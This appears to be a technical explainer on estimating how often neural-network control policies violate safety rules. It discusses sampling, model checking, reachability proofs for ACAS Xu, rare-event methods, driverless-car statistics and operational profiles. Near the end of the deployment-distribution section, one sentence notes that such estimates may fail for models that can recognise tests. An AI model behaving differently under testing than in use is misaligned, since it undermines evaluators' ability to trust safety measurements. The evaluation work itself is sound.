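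The maps showed faults that were not visible in the training curves. On one track, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, and the policy improved overall. But in an area near the start, the probability of reaching the goal fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a network whose training runs always began at the starting line found one route to the goal and never learned to drive on the other part of the ring. Starting the training runs at random points fixed this.

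Another experiment separated the network's mistakes from the difficulty of the task. It raised the chance of a failed acceleration to 50% and used an exact method to calculate the best possible probability of reaching the goal from each cell. The network came close to this value only near the goal line, so most of the shortfall elsewhere came from the network's mistakes rather than the slippery road.

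The method also worked on much larger maps. When one track was enlarged until its model had almost 150 million states, the number of runs needed per cell hardly increased, though the time per cell grew in proportion to the length of the track because each run took longer. Half-trained networks needed the most runs because they crashed in some and succeeded in others. Estimates settled quickly for bad networks, which crashed almost every time, and for good ones, which almost never crashed.

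Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that the method needs a formal model of the environment that a computer can execute. Few developers have such a model. A later tool, which Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues describe in *PyDSMC*, works with Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, so developers can use the simulator they trained in.

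### Exact checking of the states a policy reaches

If the model is small enough, a program can calculate the per-run violation probability without sampling. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) does this for policies that choose their actions at random, with probabilities set by the network. The program starts at the initial state and gets the probability of each action from the network. It follows every action with a probability above zero to every possible next state, and repeats this until it finds no new states, so the calculation leaves out states that the policy can never reach.

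The program then combines the two sources of chance. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, that route contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the chance of going there. This gives a Markov chain, which the model checker Storm can solve. Write h(s) for the probability of a violation at or after state s. It is 1 if s is itself a violation and 0 if no violation is reachable from s. For all other states,

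h(s) = sum over next states s′ of P(s, s′) · h(s′)

Solving these equations gives h for the initial state, which is the per-run violation probability.

In a simplified version of the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the policy could reach 496 states and had a 70% probability of crossing safely. The calculation took 11 seconds. In a grid world with moving obstacles, the policy had an 84% probability of colliding within 100 steps. That calculation took 22 minutes for 15,625 states.

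In a third game, Crazy Climber, the collision probability was 0% when the policy took only its most likely action in each state, and 100% when every action it might take was included. This shows how much small action probabilities can matter, but the property had no time limit. A policy that always keeps some small chance of a collision at each step is certain to collide eventually, so the 100% doesn't show whether collisions happen after ten steps or a million. A time limit would have made the figure more useful to an operator.

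The method applies only to models with a finite number of states and to policies without memory. Its running time grows with the number of states. It took 22 minutes for the 40,960 states that the Crazy Climber policy reached. At the same speed, 150 million states, as in the largest Racetrack model, would take about eight weeks. Simulation avoids this long computation but leaves a sampling error.

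### Reachability proofs and the collision-avoidance networks

A reachability proof shows that no run contains a violation. A program starts with the set of initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It repeats this for each step, and if none of the sets contains a violating state, every run is safe up to that point. The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and Marzari and colleagues note that the excess grows with the length of the run. After many steps, the set may include a collision that the real system can't reach, and the proof then fails without showing how likely a violation is.

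Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided much of this excess by working backwards from collisions. They studied the whole system of aircraft and networks, whereas most research on ACAS Xu checks single outputs of a network. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

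The program first rounds the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds to a grid, so that the networks receive a finite number of inputs. It divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small groups. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keeps only the positions from which the networks would have commanded the turn needed to reach that group. It then repeats this calculation, going back one second at a time. If a path leads back to a point where the aircraft are still out of the system's range, about 18.5 kilometres apart, the collision can happen from a normal start.

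The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the paths with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system's own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's course when the networks turned it back. A system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that wouldn't have happened without it.

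They also proved safety in a narrower case, which took about 32 minutes. If the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, it never collides under the rounded system at the moments the analysis checks, which are one second apart. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, whose outputs can differ from those of the rounded system. At 964 feet per second, just below the proved range, collisions do occur with the original networks.

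Bak and Tran then measured how well simulation would have found these failures. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations, drawing the starting conditions evenly from the allowed ranges. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one per 88,000 runs, so a single batch would almost certainly have shown that the system was unsafe.

When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were approaching the same altitude, the average was only 0.07 collisions per batch, or one in about 21 million runs, so about 93% of batches would contain none. A tester who ran one batch without collisions could correctly state with 95% confidence that the collision probability was below two in a million, but wouldn't learn that the system can steer an aircraft into a collision under ideal conditions.

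Simulation could also mislead an engineer into thinking that faster aircraft were safe. In the simulated collisions at different altitudes, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964. The simulations do give some idea of how rare collisions are, which the search's list of possible collisions doesn't show.

### Errors in the simulator

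The results of all these methods apply to a model of the environment, and more runs don't make that model more accurate. If the model is inaccurate, a million simulated runs can give a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

Small errors in a simulator compound in the same way as small violation rates. Suppose that in every state, the simulator's probabilities for the next state are close enough to the real ones that someone could draw both next states together and have them agree with probability at least 1 − η. As long as they agree at every step, the simulated run and the real run have the same outcome. Over T steps, therefore,

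|real per-run probability − simulated per-run probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^T

To keep this below one percentage point over 1,000 steps, η must be about 0.001%, and few developers could show that their simulator is that accurate.

The bound is usually too pessimistic because it assumes that any disagreement could change the outcome of the run. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 0.2% of steps, the simulator uses 0.1%, and each slip has a 1% chance of causing a collision. With η = 0.1%, the bound allows the collision probabilities over 1,000 steps to differ by 63 percentage points. They actually differ by about one point, from 1% in the simulator to 2% in reality. That is still enough to mislead a tester who uses Wald's test to choose between 1% and 2%. The test would most likely return "good" for the simulated robot, but the real robot would have twice the accepted collision probability.

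Developers can check for this kind of sensitivity by changing the simulator's assumptions and repeating the test, as Gros and colleagues did with the slippery road. Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between models and real environments as an open problem, and ask whether a guarantee should cover a set of possible environments instead of one. Idealized assumptions strengthen the evidence from a collision like those Bak and Tran found, since noise and delays are unlikely to make the system safe, but they weaken a safety proof, because the real aircraft may fail in ways the model leaves out.

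Physical runs have no simulator error, but by the rule of three, showing that the per-run violation probability is below 1% takes about 300 violation-free runs in real operating conditions.

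## How rare a violation can be measured?

Random sampling can measure a violation rate of 1% with a few thousand draws, but a rate of one in a million takes about 100 million. In a simulator, testers can reduce that number by steering the test towards violations and then correcting the estimate for this. They can't do the same with physical systems, so the time available for testing limits how rare a violation they can measure.

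### Relative error

For rare violations, the useful measure of precision is the relative error, which is the typical error divided by the rate itself. Each draw counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of n independent draws has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error. Dividing it by p gives

relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np))

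When the violation rate p is small, the relative error of an estimate from n samples is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of violations. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 violations, however rare they are. At a rate of one in a million, that means 100 million samples. Fewer samples are needed to show only that the rate is below one in a million: by the zero-violation formula, about 3 million samples with no violations are enough at 95% confidence.

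The time needed to collect 100 million samples depends on what each sample is. At the speed that Marzari and colleagues measured for the ACAS Xu networks, 100 million single decisions would take a minute. Whole runs take much longer. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid robot whose runs took about 2.5 seconds each, so 100 million runs would take about eight years.

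### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for simulating the transmission of particles. The method requires a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to a violation and reaches 0 when the violation occurs. For the rule that a robot must not drive towards an obstacle, the score could be the network's value for "forward" minus the higher of its values for the two turns. A score of −5 is then safe by a wide margin, and a score of −0.1 is close to a violation.

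The method sets a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on, ending at 0. An input that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so the violation rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ last level before 0)

Suppose there are six levels, and each of the six probabilities is 0.1. Their product is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 10,000 samples per level, the program works as follows:

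1. It draws 10,000 random inputs, scores them and sets the first level at the score that the top 1,000 reach. The first probability is therefore 0.1.
2. It discards the other 9,000 and copies the survivors at random until it has 10,000 again.
3. It moves each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the input region or drops below the current level. This spreads the copies over the part of the region above that level.
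4. It scores the copies, sets the next level at the score that the top 1,000 reach, and repeats the process until the level arrives at 0.

The last probability usually differs from 0.1. For example, if 4,000 of the 10,000 samples in the sixth round are violations, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million.

If the samples in each round were independent, each probability of 0.1 would have a relative error of √(0.9/1,000), or 3%. The six errors would combine to √6 × 3%, or about 7.3%. Plain sampling would need 185 million draws to match that error.

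Splitting uses only 60,000 samples here, but every small step also runs the network. With 1,000 steps per sample, the five rounds of moves take 50 million network runs, so at a violation rate of one in a million, splitting reduces the number of runs by less than a factor of four compared with plain sampling. The advantage grows as violations get rarer. At one in a billion, splitting takes three more rounds, for a total of 80 million network runs, while plain sampling takes a thousand times as many draws, for a total of 123 billion.

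Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks. They tested it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties specified for this network, 172 had violations. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion plain samples missed 8 of them. Both methods correctly returned a rate of 0 for the other 328. A splitting run typically took 3 seconds and a plain sampling run 3 minutes. Where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure, the two estimates agreed closely.

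If a policy has no violations, the levels keep rising by ever smaller amounts and never reach 0. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the program once the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report a rate of 0. In one experiment, the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁰⁹. This is far smaller than any limit plain sampling could establish, but it isn't a statistical bound in the same sense, because it relies on the moved samples representing the whole region above each level.

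The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. Images with more pixels needed more small steps for the same accuracy.

Later papers applied rare-event methods more widely. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) includes random forests, which combine many decision trees, and *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) covers a network's robustness across its inputs rather than around a single one. Branch and bound is too imprecise at these rates. After an hour, its upper and lower bounds on the ACAS Xu networks were still at least 2,000 in a million apart.

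### How splitting can miss violations

Suppose an input region contains two separate sets of violations. One has a probability of one in a million, and the scores rise steadily towards it. The other is ten times as likely, at one in 100,000, but it is surrounded by inputs with very low scores.

The first 10,000 draws have about a 90% chance of missing the pocket. If they miss it, later samples are very unlikely to reach it, because the program rejects steps to the low-scoring inputs they would have to pass through. The program then reports a rate of about one in a million, although the true rate is 11 times higher. In the other 10% of cases, a draw lands in the pocket and the estimate is typically around one in 10,000, which is much too high. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the program twice has an 82% chance of missing the pocket both times and getting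 two similar, wrong answers.

A different score might lead the samples to the pocket, but the tester would have to suspect that the pocket exists. Plain sampling doesn't depend on the score. If ten million plain samples contained no violations, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the total rate is below 0.3 in a million. In this example, ten million plain samples would almost certainly hit the pocket about 100 times.

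### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests the situations most likely to cause failures more often than they occur in use, and gives those results less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each result gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the average of weight × outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

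Suppose 1% of a robot's starting positions are difficult, and the policy fails in one run in 1,000 from these and one in 10 million from the rest. The overall failure probability is about one in 100,000, so 100,000 plain runs would contain about one failure. If the tester instead starts half the runs from difficult positions, 100,000 runs would contain about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 100,000, or one in 100,000. Its relative error is about 14%, and plain sampling would need 5 million runs to match it.

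The best test distribution depends on f(x), the chance that the policy fails from position x. Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). In the example, the policy is 10,000 times as likely to fail from a difficult position as from an ordinary one, so the tester should make each difficult position 100 times as likely to be chosen. Since only 1% of positions are difficult, this splits the tests almost evenly between the two groups, as in the test above.

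The method gives the right answer on average if the test can reach every situation in which the policy can fail, but a single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose the tester has misjudged the ordinary positions, and the policy fails in one of every 100,000 runs from them. The true failure probability is then about two in 100,000, but there is a 61% chance that none of the 50,000 runs from ordinary positions fails. In that case, the tester sees the same 50 or so failures as before and reports one in 100,000, with an apparent relative error of 14%.

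### Learned failure predictors

A tester rarely knows which starting positions are difficult, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict f(x). After training on 300,000 runs, their humanoid policy failed only once in about 110,000 runs, which left far too few failures for the network to learn from. They therefore used data from earlier stages of training, when the policy failed more often. The network takes the starting condition and the stage of training as inputs. It learns from whether each run failed, so it doesn't need a score for near misses.

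This works if the weaker versions fail in the same kinds of situations as the final one. Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, so if every prediction is ten times too high, the test still favours the same starting conditions by the same amounts. To choose a test run, the program draws a starting condition from its usual distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x), using the predicted f. It simulates only the conditions it keeps, which saves time because a prediction is much faster than a run.

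The experiments used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid, which failed if it fell. The search program repeatedly drew a batch of starting conditions and ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk. The search figures in the table are medians over five policies per task.

| Task | Goal | Random runs | Runs with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
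| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | Estimate failure probability within a factor of 3, at 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Estimate failure probability within a factor of 3, at 95% confidence | 510,000 | 15,000 |

On the humanoid task, the predictor reduced the average time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. It helped much less with estimating the probability of failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the total.

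The predictor also helped choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. After 500,000 random runs, 36 still had no failures, so random testing could not rank those 36. The policy chosen with the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

A predictor can miss failures that only appear late in training, because the weaker versions of the policy provide no examples of them. A simpler method in the same paper shows how this can happen. It reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training and found no failures for one of the five humanoid policies. That policy had learned to handle those conditions but still failed from others.

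As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues used a predictor for the humanoid that predicts higher risk for unfamiliar starting conditions. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the predictor and using the plain estimate if it finds at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This second precaution catches a bad predictor only when failures are common enough for plain sampling to find.

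They argue that their estimates must have covered all the important failures, because a neglected kind of failure would have a very large weight and make the estimates vary widely. They have good evidence for this, having checked the humanoid estimates against 20 million plain runs. Without such a check, a tester would see the variation only if a neglected failure happened to occur during the test.

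### Testing real systems

For civil airliners, the most frequently quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

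By the zero-violation formula, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours on average takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 systems running day and night.

Butler and Finelli (1993) used a stricter requirement in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

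Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after t hours without a failure. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without a failure is only 50%. A tester who wants even odds of a billion more hours without a failure must therefore observe a billion such hours first. The analysis also allows for prior evidence, but strong confidence after a short test has to come mostly from that evidence.

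Engineers also tried to predict reliability from the rate at which they found and fixed bugs. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers found successive bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs appear early and get fixed, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

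Faster testing can help if a system makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system with one input per day would take 1.3 years if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They didn't think faster testing could help with flight control, where the computer handles at least ten inputs per second and has little spare capacity.

Small neural networks can now run much faster than real time. At one decision per second, 3 billion hours contain about 11 trillion decisions, and an ACAS Xu network could make that many in 75 days at the speed Marzari and colleagues measured. But the simulator would also have to accurately model situations that arise once in a billion hours, which engineers may never have observed.

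According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also notes that the technique can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### How many miles driverless cars need

Road deaths are frequent enough that a large fleet can collect relevant evidence within years. In 2013, US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher:

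ln(20) / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

At the time, the developer with the most experience had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Measuring the death rate would take much longer than showing that it was below a limit. For a fleet as safe as human drivers, measuring it with a relative error of 10% would require observing about 100 deaths, which would take about 9.2 billion miles of driving.

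Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports driving millions of miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. Waymo still says it doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report those crashes separately.

The 275 million miles are enough only if there are no deaths. The same calculation requires 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a death caused by another driver would count too.

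The national average is also a poor comparison for these cars. It includes freeways, while Waymo's human benchmarks cover surface streets in the areas where it operates. It counts deaths per mile, but Waymo recommends counting vehicles involved in crashes. In 2022, the average police-reported crash in the US involved 1.8 vehicles, so human drivers were involved in crashes more often than the number of crashes per mile suggests. A benchmark that counted vehicles would be higher, and it would take fewer miles to show that the cars beat it.

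The evidence on injuries is much stronger because they are more common. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of 58. Three crashes are too few to measure the rate precisely, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 8.8, which is still 85% below 58. This calculation accounts only for chance variation, not for errors in the human benchmark.

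An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million autonomous miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo therefore had about 64 crashes, enough to estimate its crash rate with a relative error of about 12.5%.

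This evidence became available only after Waymo had put its cars into service, as Kalra and Paddock's argument would predict. Waymo says it uses other methods to decide whether a software release is safe enough, and checks those decisions afterwards against the crash record. The record combines many versions of the software. If a new release had to qualify on its own miles, it would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 55 weeks at 5 million miles per week.

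## Over which inputs should the fraction be taken?

The comparison between driverless cars and human drivers depended on which roads the miles covered. A violation rate likewise depends on which inputs the tester draws, so it is undefined until someone specifies the input region and the probability distribution over it.

### The region and its units

Suppose a policy has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and breaks its rule only inside a square with sides of 0.1. The square has an area of 0.01, so the violation rate is 1%. Now the tester doubles the range of both inputs, and the policy obeys the rule everywhere in the added area. The full input region now has an area of 4, so the rate falls to 0.01/4, or 0.25%, even though the policy fails on the same inputs as before. With five inputs, doubling every range would divide the rate by 32, and with nine inputs by 512.

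A vendor could therefore lower a policy's violation rate by adding easy situations to the specification. A cautious engineer who widens the region would lower it too. Two rates are comparable only if they are measured over the same region.

For a fixed region, the violation rate can still depend on the units in which inputs are drawn evenly. Suppose a rule covers obstacles between 1 and 10 metres away, and the policy breaks it whenever the obstacle is closer than 2 metres. If the tester draws distances evenly, the violation rate is 1/9, or 11%. If the network instead takes the inverse of the distance as its input, the region runs from 0.1 to 1 and the violations from 0.5 to 1, so drawing inputs evenly gives a rate of 0.5/0.9, or 56%.

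The choice of inputs can also change how two policies compare. In the robot navigation tests by He and colleagues, the TD3 and RCPO policies passed the safety check about equally often on states from successful runs, but RCPO passed it more often (91.7% against 85.2%) on states from runs that ended in a collision.

### From the measured rate to the rate in use

A measured rate does limit the rate in use if the two distributions aren't too different. Write u(x) for the probability density of input x under uniform sampling and q(x) for its density in deployment. Suppose no input is more than W times as likely in deployment as in the test, so q(x) ≤ W · u(x) everywhere. Adding up over the set V of violating inputs gives

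deployment rate = ∫ q(x) dx over V ≤ W · ∫ u(x) dx over V = W · measured rate

With W = 50, a measured uniform rate of 1% allows a deployment rate of up to 50%. The policy would reach that limit if all deployment inputs were spread evenly over 2% of the region and violations filled half of that 2%. To guarantee a deployment rate below 0.1%, the tester must show a uniform rate below 0.002%. That takes about 150,000 samples with no violations at 95% confidence, compared with 2,995 if the tester could sample directly from the deployment distribution.

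W is usually large when a policy has many inputs. If the inputs are independent and each one stays within half of its range in real use, each input multiplies W by 2. W is 4 for two inputs, 32 for five and 512 for nine. At 512, a measured rate of 1% gives a limit above 100%, which is uninformative. For W to stay at 50 with nine inputs, no value of any input could be more than about 1.5 times as likely in real use as in the test.

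Correlation between inputs raises W further. Two neighbouring laser readings on a robot are usually almost equal. If each ranges from 0 to 1 and they never differ by more than 0.01, they stay within a strip that covers 2% of the square of possible pairs. This correlation alone makes W at least 50. If the two readings were always equal, the strip would have no area and no finite W would exist.

A tester who knows the ratio q(x)/u(x) for each input can do better than this limit by reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. Suppose 10,000 uniform draws contain 100 violations. If 80 are on inputs a tenth as likely in use as in the test, and 20 are on inputs three times as likely, the weighted count is 80 × 0.1 + 20 × 3 = 68, and the estimated deployment rate is 0.68% instead of 1%. The tester doesn't have to run the policy again, but reweighting can need up to W times as many samples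 as drawing from the deployment distribution to reach the same precision.

Another limit uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. The violating inputs are one such set, so

|deployment rate − measured rate| ≤ total variation distance

Suppose 30% of a robot's test inputs came from narrow aisles, the share in real use is 40%, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance is 0.1, so a measured rate of 1% allows a deployment rate of up to 11%. The limit based on W is much tighter here, at 1.33%, because no input is more than 4/3 times as likely in real use as in the test. But if the only difference is that 0.5% of the inputs in real use are of a kind that never appeared in the test, W is infinite, while the total variation distance is 0.005 and the deployment rate can be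 at most 1.5%. Because the total variation limit adds the distance to the measured rate, it can support a claim of 0.1% only if the distance is less than 0.001.

All these corrections assume that the policy responds to an input the same way in a test as in use, which may not be true of models that can recognise tests. They also assume that inputs arise by chance, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses them.

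### Policies with memory

Some policies also depend on what happened earlier. A recurrent neural network keeps a hidden state, a short list of numbers that it updates at every step to summarise its observations so far. Its next action depends on both the current observation and this hidden state, so a tester has to decide which hidden states to sample. Most combinations of numbers don't correspond to any history the policy could have encountered.

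Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. Their agents crossed a grid with obstacles and could see only the neighbouring cells. For a given position, they asked how many hidden states would make the agent move into an obstacle. Their method, RNN-ProVe, records pairs of positions and hidden states during training, then uses them to train a classifier that predicts whether a hidden state is reachable at a given position. It samples hidden states uniformly, discards those classified as unreachable, and counts violations among the rest.

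The table compares a million uniform draws with the draws the classifier accepted. The baseline is a slower method that calculates the fraction instead of estimating it from samples.

| Grid | All hidden states | Accepted as reachable | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.44% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% | no result in 45 minutes |

On the smallest grid, the classifier accepted 127,359 of the million draws. Violations among the accepted draws made up 0.18% of all draws, so over 99% of the violations found by uniform sampling were on hidden states that the classifier labeled unreachable.

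The baseline for the smallest grid used the exact set of reachable states, so its 1.44% is good evidence that the classifier worked well there. For the 8 × 8 grid, the baseline used the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the two results would agree even if the classifier were wrong.

Marzari and Marchesini also give a guarantee whose margin is the sum of three errors: the classifier's error rate on held-out examples, the uncertainty in that error rate, and the sampling error in the share of violations. For the 4 × 4 grid, these are about 0.03, 0.485 and 0.485 percentage points, which gives a margin of 1 point at 99% confidence.

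This sum is too small, because the classifier's errors are a share of all the draws, while the 1.42% is a share of the accepted ones. Suppose the classifier misjudges 0.5% of the million draws, or 5,000. If all of them are unreachable states that it wrongly accepted, they make up 3.9% of the 127,359 accepted draws, so they could change the result by 3.9 points instead of 0.5. In general, if the classifier misjudges a share e of all draws and accepts a share a, then

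error in the violation share ≤ e / a

Because 12.7% of inputs are accepted, the classifier's error rate among them can be almost eight times its overall rate. For the 4 × 4 grid, the margin grows from 1 percentage point to about 4.5, which still rules out the 23.87% from uniform sampling. For the 16 × 16 grid, where the classifier was less accurate, the margin grows from 2.6 points to about 17, so the guarantee no longer separates 0.79% from 4.94%.

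Classifier error would carry over unchanged if the method reported violations as a share of all draws. The paper's formal definition divides by the volume of all hidden states, reachable or not. But by that definition, the result for the 4 × 4 grid should be about 0.18%, and the reported 1.42% would be off by more than its margin of 1 point.

The corrected margins also assume that the held-out examples contain reachable and unreachable states in the same proportions as the draws. If half of the held-out examples were reachable, the multiplier could be nearly 14. If all of them were reachable, the test wouldn't detect any wrongly accepted states.

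The 1.42% figure is still not the chance of a violation in use. It weights every reachable hidden state equally, although the policy may reach some constantly and others almost never. The recorded states also come from training, when the agent was exploring, so some may result from histories that the finished policy would avoid.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers dealt with this question long before neural networks became common. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave a method for quantifying how people will use a system, so that developers can test the most-used functions most. His later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, defines an operational profile as a complete list of a system's operations with the probability of each.

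Musa's method allocates test cases to operations in proportion to their real use. In the article's example, a call-forwarding service adapted from a project at AT&T, forwarding a fax accounted for 17% of use, so 85 of the 500 test cases went to that operation. Within each operation, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes that the software handles differently, such as local and other numbers, and picks among the classes with equal probability.

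The frequencies can come from an earlier release, a similar product, field data or the business case for the new product. Musa argues that even a profile with errors is far better than none. This is convincing when the profile is used to divide up test effort, because a small error wastes only a few test cases. A claim about a very low violation rate is more sensitive to such errors. If a situation in which the policy always fails makes up 0.1% of real use and the profile puts it at 0.01%, the estimate is too low by 0.09 percentage points, which could be most of the true rate.

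For a learned policy, the simplest way to use a profile is to record inputs from real operation and count violations on them. The recorded data define the distribution, so no one has to write down a formula for it. However, the record may be too small to contain rare situations, and retraining the policy requires a new record.

### Weighting cells of inputs

A few recorded inputs can support more tests if the tester also checks the inputs around them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed a method for this, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended it. The method divides the input region into small cells and estimates two numbers for each: the probability that an input in real use falls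 in the cell, and the share of the cell on which the network is wrong. The overall error rate is

error rate = sum over cells of (probability of the cell) × (error rate in the cell)

If all the cells are equally likely, this is the uniform rate. The error rate in each cell can come from random sampling, from multilevel splitting if errors are rare, or from a verifier. The method estimates the cell probabilities by placing a smooth bump on each recorded data point and adding up the bumps.

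In the main example, a network sorts points on a square of 250 × 250 cells into two classes. The average error rate is 0.298% if all cells count equally and 0.489% if each cell is weighted by how often inputs fall in it. The weighted rate is higher because the network makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, which is also where most of the data lie.

Weighting can also lower the rate. On the MNIST digits, Zhao and colleagues found an unweighted rate of 10.7% and a weighted rate of 3.65%. The unweighted figure covers only the 170,000 most-used cells, so it isn't a rate for the whole region. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, weighting made little difference, with rates of 23.8% and 23.4%.

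There is reason to doubt the exact figures, because the 0.489% is much lower than the network's 1.8% error on ordinary test data. Both estimate the same quantity if the data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes. One possible cause of the gap is how the method handles a cell with no recorded data. It takes the network's most common answer there as correct, so a cell where the network is always wrong gets an error rate of zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a network fails badly across a whole area.

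The stated upper limit is also doubtful. Both papers give 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, which matches their formula only if the number they list as the variance is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

The first of these problems mostly disappears for safety specifications. A classifier needs a correct label for every cell, but a specification already defines which outputs break the rule.

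The number of cells is a more lasting difficulty because it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For images, both papers use a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile from those. Zhao and colleagues then check only the most-used cells. They suggest covering, for example, 99% of use and assuming the worst about the rest. That assumption adds a percentage point to the error rate, so claiming an error rate of 0.1% would require far higher coverage. Dong and colleagues instead check a random sample of small areas around recorded images and take a weighted average.

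They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, such as a pipe and its docking cage, and to a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. For the vehicle, the images recorded on simulated missions were spread fairly evenly, so weighting changed little. For the robot, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs. Adversarial training reduced the robot's average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the weighted assessment indicated that a loss this large can make the network less reliable overall.

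### When no one knows the deployment distribution

An operational profile is available only if someone knows how the policy will be used. A vendor may sell the same policy to a hospital and a warehouse, or release it before any operator has recorded data. The main argument for a rate over the whole region is that it doesn't favour one use over another.

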